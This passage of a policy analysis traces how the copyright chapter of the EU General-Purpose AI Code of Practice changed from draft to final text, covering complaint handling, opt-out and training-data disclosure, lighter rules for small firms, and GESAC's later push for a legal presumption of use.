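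COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) discusses Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download large collections of books, many of them pirated. The third draft's rule on pirate sites would not have applied, because this is not web crawling. The dataset measure might have applied, but it would only have led a company to ask about robots.txt, which does not show whether a book was pirated. COMMUNIA saw no reason to limit the rule to web crawling, since the AI Act requires a copyright policy however a provider obtains the works.

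The chairs deleted the dataset measure from the final text. The rules on paywalls, pirate sites and opt-outs still cover crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, so a company can't avoid them by hiring a contractor to crawl. For material third parties collected independently, the text has only a clause stating that copyright law continues to apply. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the firm William Fry also found safeguards missing here.

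The deletion resolves the coalition's worry about warranties, because the Code no longer encourages providers to collect them. It is still the worst result for rightsholders on any of the three routes, since they asked for stricter checks and got none. It also creates a bad incentive, because a signatory that crawls pages itself takes on duties that it can avoid by downloading the same pages from someone else's archive. The AI Office could object that a copyright policy that ignores such archives falls short of the AI Act, but it would have to base that objection on the Act itself.

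### Lighter rules for small companies

The European Commission said that the chairs had considered proportionality in the second draft, including the size of the provider. The chairs waived several performance indicators for small and medium-sized companies. These indicators were records a provider could use to show that it had kept a commitment. A start-up would not have had to document how it ensured lawful access, which pirate sites it excluded or how it assessed datasets.

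The January letter objected that small companies "do not enjoy derogations from copyright law". The co-signers argued that size might affect how a company fulfils its duties under the AI Act but should not exempt it from them. The draft had not exempted small companies from the measures in this section, because the commitments themselves applied to everyone. But the AI Office would have found it hard to check a company that kept no records.

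Both sides could cite the same sentence in Recital 109 of the AI Act. It calls for "simplified ways of compliance" for small companies, but begins "Without prejudice to Union copyright law".

The third draft had no performance indicators for companies of any size, and its recital on company size covered every commitment. In the final text, the recital covers only commitments "that require proportionate measures". The word "proportionate" appears in just one of the measures, on preventing models from reproducing protected works in their output. A start-up therefore has the same duties on paywalls and pirate sites as Google. GESAC's coalition got nearly all it wanted on this point, but because the indicators were dropped, large companies no longer promise those records either.

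### What providers and their allies wanted

Much of the industry's public criticism concerned the Code as a whole. The German industry federation BDI complained of costly reporting and compliance burdens in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

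*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the second draft's due diligence on datasets was unclear and created a substantial liability risk, and that the Code went beyond both the AI Act and copyright law. It asks for a "reasonable efforts" standard for due diligence and opt-outs. GESAC's coalition was attacking that standard, which the second draft already used for most of the dataset checks.

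The practical argument for this is sound up to a point, because nobody can investigate who owns every work in a dataset drawn from billions of web pages. The chairs accepted this when they ruled out work-by-work checks in the second and third drafts. But random sampling is a standard way to check large quantities, and the paper doesn't estimate its cost. Deleting the measure altogether went further than the request in the paper.

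The argument that a Code must not add to the law is stronger, and COMMUNIA also made it. It works well against a new definition of lawful access, but hardly applies to a ban on circumventing paywalls, which is already in the law, or to a list of sites drawn from official decisions.

Industry reactions to the final text support this. The digital association Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act, though it still wanted less bureaucracy. CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, was more critical. Its *AI Act* (2025) said that the copyright section "has worsened" and that it included measures outside the Act's remit, such as those on complaint handling, search engines and the process for new opt-outs. It did not mention paywalls or pirate sites.

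## Complaints, disclosure and the demand for enforceable rules

A songwriter who thinks a signatory has broken its promises on crawling can complain to the company. The chairs changed the rules for such complaints in every round of drafting. The table compares the European Commission's first, second and third drafts with the final text by Peukert and Castets-Renard.

| | First draft (5.3) | Second draft (2.11) | Third draft (I.2.6) | Final text (1.5) |
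|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint channel | Encouragement | Commitment (smaller firms exempt) | Commitment | Commitment |
| Who may complain | Rightsholders and their representatives, including collective management bodies | "Affected rightsholders" | Affected rightsholders and their authorised representatives, including collective management organisations | As in the third draft |
| About what | Use of a work to develop a model | Unauthorised use of a specific work for training, where no exception applies | Breach of the Code's copyright commitments | Breach of the Code's copyright commitments |
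| When the provider may refuse | No rule | It may take steps against frequent, manifestly unfounded complaints | If the complaint is manifestly unfounded or excessive, particularly through repetition | If the complaint is manifestly unfounded, or identical to one from the same rightsholder that it has already answered |
| What the provider must do | Encouragement to have "appropriate" procedures | Have an internal process for handling complaints (a performance indicator) | No rule | Act diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time |

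The most important change came in the third draft, which replaced complaints about the use of a work with complaints about breaches of the Code. Suppose a songwriter's lyrics appear on a licensed site that admits every crawler. Under the second draft, she could have complained that a company trained on her words without permission, as long as she could argue that no exception covered the copying. Under the final text, that complaint falls outside the mechanism, because a company breaks no commitment by copying an open page or by downloading her song in somebody else's dataset.

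There is a case for the narrower rule. Lawyers still dispute the exceptions and opt-outs that determine whether a company infringed copyright, and staff handling infringement complaints would be judging their own employer. The company's engineers can at least check whether a crawler ignored a robots.txt file on a particular day. But most authors want to complain about the use of their work, and under the final text they have to go to court to do that.

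In a statement published by the European Writers' Council on 28 March 2025, GESAC and its co-signers called the third draft's complaint mechanism "an empty gesture". They objected that it covered only breaches of the Code and that the chairs, Peukert and Castets-Renard, had not specified what providers should do to resolve complaints. The final version keeps the same scope but adds a duty to act on complaints. It sets no deadline in days, and a provider could presumably "act" by explaining why it disagrees. The measure does not oblige the provider to delete anything, pay anyone or submit to an outside appeal. "Empty gesture" is too harsh for the final version, but the objection about the missing remedy still holds.

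The final code gives authors' societies more protection against having complaints refused as repetitive. Under the third draft, a society that filed thousands of similar complaints for its members risked having them refused. A provider can now refuse a repeat only if it has already answered an identical complaint from the same rightsholder.

A society that cannot resolve a complaint with the company has no formal right to take it to the AI Office, though it can still write to the office. Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives a right of complaint to downstream providers, meaning companies that build products on someone else's model, and does not mention rightsholders.

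Industry thought the chairs had already gone too far. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), noted that the first draft introduced obligations not in the AI Act, and CCIA Europe later listed complaint handling among them. Article 53 contains nothing about complaints. Still, a company can hardly run a policy of respecting opt-outs if nobody can tell it when its crawlers fail to respect them.

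### What providers must publish

A complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", so its chances depend on what the rightsholder can find out.

The second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy. The third draft only encouraged them to do so, as does the final Code. The first draft also included a promise to give the AI Office, on request, information about data sources and authorisations to use protected content. Rightsholders would not have seen this information, but the regulator could have used it to check what companies told rightsholders. The chairs dropped the promise from the copyright section a month later.

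The first two drafts required providers to publish how they complied with rightsholders' opt-outs, including the names of their crawlers. The third required only "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain this information, with publication as one example. GESAC's coalition said that the draft "removes entirely" the transparency requirements on this point. That was an exaggeration, though a provider could have complied by answering emails one at a time. The final text requires publication again, along with a way for rightsholders to receive automatic notice of updates.

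This lets a website owner learn the name of a new crawler and block it, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a company has already copied a particular song.

### The training-data summary

The AI Office handled the public summary of training content separately from the Code. *Template for summary of training data* (2025), the office's slides of 17 January for the copyright working group, quotes Recital 107 of the AI Act, under which the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed". The Commission published the finished template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, quotes the template's aim as "a common minimal baseline".

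The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) lists what a summary should contain. A provider describes its public and private datasets and names all the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, it names its crawlers, gives the collection period, describes the content and lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

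A large company that scraped ten million domains would therefore name a million of them, while a small one that scraped 100,000 would name only 1,000. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers and finds its domain on the list has good reason to question the company. A composer who finds a lyrics site on the list learns that the company scraped it, but not whether it took her song. If the song was on a fan's blog, the blog probably won't be listed.

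The Commission also recommends that providers answer rightsholders' requests about works on specific domains, but they don't have to.

The March statement had asked for much more. Its signatories argued that meaningful disclosure was possible "with little technical or financial effort" and warned providers against using trade secret law to hide infringements. They were probably right about the effort for crawled pages, since a crawler finds each page by its address and a company can record the addresses. Identifying every protected work on those pages would be harder, because copyright arises without registration and there is no complete catalogue to check them against.

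Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason not to publish a full list of web addresses, but a much weaker reason not to answer a newspaper that asks about its own website. It is hard to see why the Commission left such answers optional.

### Why proof matters

GESAC and its co-signers insisted that the Code "must also be coupled with an effective template" for the summary. Without evidence that a company used a song, a society cannot substantiate a complaint about it and will struggle in court. COMMUNIA had also pointed out that the first draft's transparency measures were not connected to the summary. The final text connects them only in a recital, which describes the two duties as complementary.

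The Hungarian case against Google shows how difficult it is to prove that a model was trained on particular works. Advocate General Szpunar saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he accepted that its chatbot had presumably used them to answer users' queries. Outsiders can inspect a chatbot's answers but not the data used to train it.

A model's output sometimes also reveals what was in its training data. GEMA, GESAC's German member, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and on 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich found that the lyrics had been in the training data. According to GESAC (2026), the court found that the models had stored the lyrics almost entirely and reproduced them, and held that the text and data mining exception does not cover such memorisation. GESAC's claim in the same document that proving infringement without transparency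 is "practically impossible" is therefore too strong. But models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, so this kind of proof works better for hits than for obscure songs.

### Rejection and approval

On 30 July 2025, GESAC and 39 other organisations rejected the Code, the template and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. In the European Writers' Council's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025), they said that the Code did not strike a fair balance and that the template would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and Parliament and the Member States to challenge the process behind it.

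Five days earlier, the European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) had urged Member States to improve the two texts or object to them. This was the council's own position, not GESAC's.

The joint statement is angrier in tone and much less specific than the one in March. It does not discuss individual measures, so it does not credit the chairs for the new duty to act on complaints or for restoring the publication of opt-out information. Its claim that the outcome was "to the sole benefit" of AI companies is hard to reconcile with those changes.

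The Commission and the AI Board, in which the Member States sit, instead found the Code adequate. They assessed whether it covers providers' duties under the AI Act, and the duty behind the copyright chapter is to have a policy. The coalition cared about whether authors could use the Code to enforce their rights. The Code can cover the duties in the Act and still be of little use to authors, because it gives them no remedy and no way to look up a song.

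### Signatories and enforcement

The complaint mechanism exists only at companies that signed the copyright chapter. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta and xAI did not, so authors' societies cannot use the mechanism against them.

Both must still comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, the AI Office supervises all providers under Article 53, whether they signed or not, and checks their summaries against the template. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The office does not appear to have announced any copyright penalty by early December, and the list of agreed opt-out protocols was still unfinished in the autumn.

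Mishcon de Reya explains that providers of models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 also have longer to publish a summary, until 2 August 2027. This group includes many of the models that rightsholders complained about during the drafting.

### GESAC turns to new legislation

By 2026 GESAC was focused on getting a new law passed. On 28 January, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopted a report on generative AI and copyright. GESAC applauded it the same day in a press release, *European Parliament's Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors' rights* (2026), and singled out the report's call for a "presumption mechanism" that would lead to a functioning licensing market. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March.

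GESAC set out its own demands on 24 June, in reply to a Commission call for evidence. It wrote that the AI Office's instruments had "significantly weakened the practical effectiveness" of the AI Act's copyright provisions, perhaps even made them obsolete, and that it had become unrealistic to rely on the Act alone to create a licensing market. It did not want the Commission to respond with more guidance or voluntary frameworks. It also opposed a central EU registry of opt-outs, which it thought would add complexity without solving the main problems.

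Some of GESAC's demands went well beyond what the Code could have contained. It wants AI services, and businesses that use AI-generated output, such as broadcasters and streaming platforms, to pay creators when that output competes with their work. It cited a study by the consultancy Goldmedia, which estimated that music creators in Germany and France could lose 27 per cent of their revenue by 2028.

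### How a presumption of use would work

An author who sues an AI company normally has to prove that the company copied her work. In the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), members asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not met its transparency duties, the court would assume that the provider had used the work unless the provider proved otherwise.

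Even then, the author would not necessarily win. A company could still argue that the text and data mining exception allowed it to use the song, and a songwriter without a valid opt-out might lose on that point. Parliament's text is not entirely clear here, because according to a recital the presumption would trigger "all applicable legal consequences" for infringement. Parliament also wanted the provider to pay the reasonable legal costs of a rightsholder who wins, which matters to authors whose legal fees would exceed the value of their claims.

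The best argument for the presumption is that the provider, not the author, has the evidence. The presumption would also give providers a reason to publish more than the template requires.

GESAC would extend the presumption beyond the original training to fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and to cases where a chatbot looks up a work to answer a question. Parliament proposed much the same scope, but GESAC would also have the presumption apply automatically when a company refuses to cooperate in good faith with authors' societies and major rightsholders "with a view to obtain licences".

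This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a refusal to negotiate is poor evidence that a company used protected works. A developer that trained only on recordings it owns has no reason to buy a licence. GESAC would let it clear itself by providing "detailed and verifiable information" that it had not used protected works, but it might have to do this for every society that approached it.

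The law firm Baker Botts argues in *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright* that companies may find the presumption hard to rebut because they may be unable to show which materials a system did or did not use for a particular output. This problem is serious in disputes about output but less so in disputes about training, because a developer that has kept its dataset can search it for a song's lyrics. Searching for sound recordings is harder, and no search is possible if the developer has deleted the data.

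Parliament's transparency standard creates a further difficulty because it calls for an itemised list of every protected work that a provider used in training. Without a complete register of copyright works, no developer that trains on the open web could be sure its list was complete, so the presumption might apply to nearly all of them, however honest they were. It would be fairer to apply the presumption when a company fails to keep and disclose the addresses of the pages it crawled, since companies could comply with that duty.

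Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper of 10 November, challenges the aim behind the presumption. It argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot cover most of the content in training data, and that deals are mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. It proposes a collective remuneration mechanism instead. GESAC also says that existing deals go mostly to major rightsholders, but concludes that authors' societies should license on behalf of everyone else. Licensing through these societies would do little for the many people whose posts and photographs end up in training data but who don't belong to one.

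### The Commission's reply

In its reply to Parliament's resolution, the Commission promised to investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement, and to "explore the need" for further mechanisms to help them get information and for measures to make licensing easier. It did not mention a presumption. Parliament had also urged signatories to publish their copyright policies and to run a time-bound complaint mechanism with "effective redress". The Commission did not directly address either request, but it described the Code as a flexible instrument that it intends to update.

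In its call for evidence, the Commission mentioned mediation or arbitration as a way to facilitate licensing. GESAC replied that without a presumption and clear rights in law, this would only give AI companies "another pretext" to avoid respecting creators' rights. That is plausible, because a company that believes it may copy for free has little reason to compromise in mediation.

On 29 September 2026, the Commission opened its wider copyright consultation. It covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times. Satellifacts' *consultation sur l'IA générative et le piratage jusqu'au 3 novembre* (2026) reported that the Commission was considering "targeted changes" to EU copyright legislation. The Commission does not appear to have proposed any by early December.
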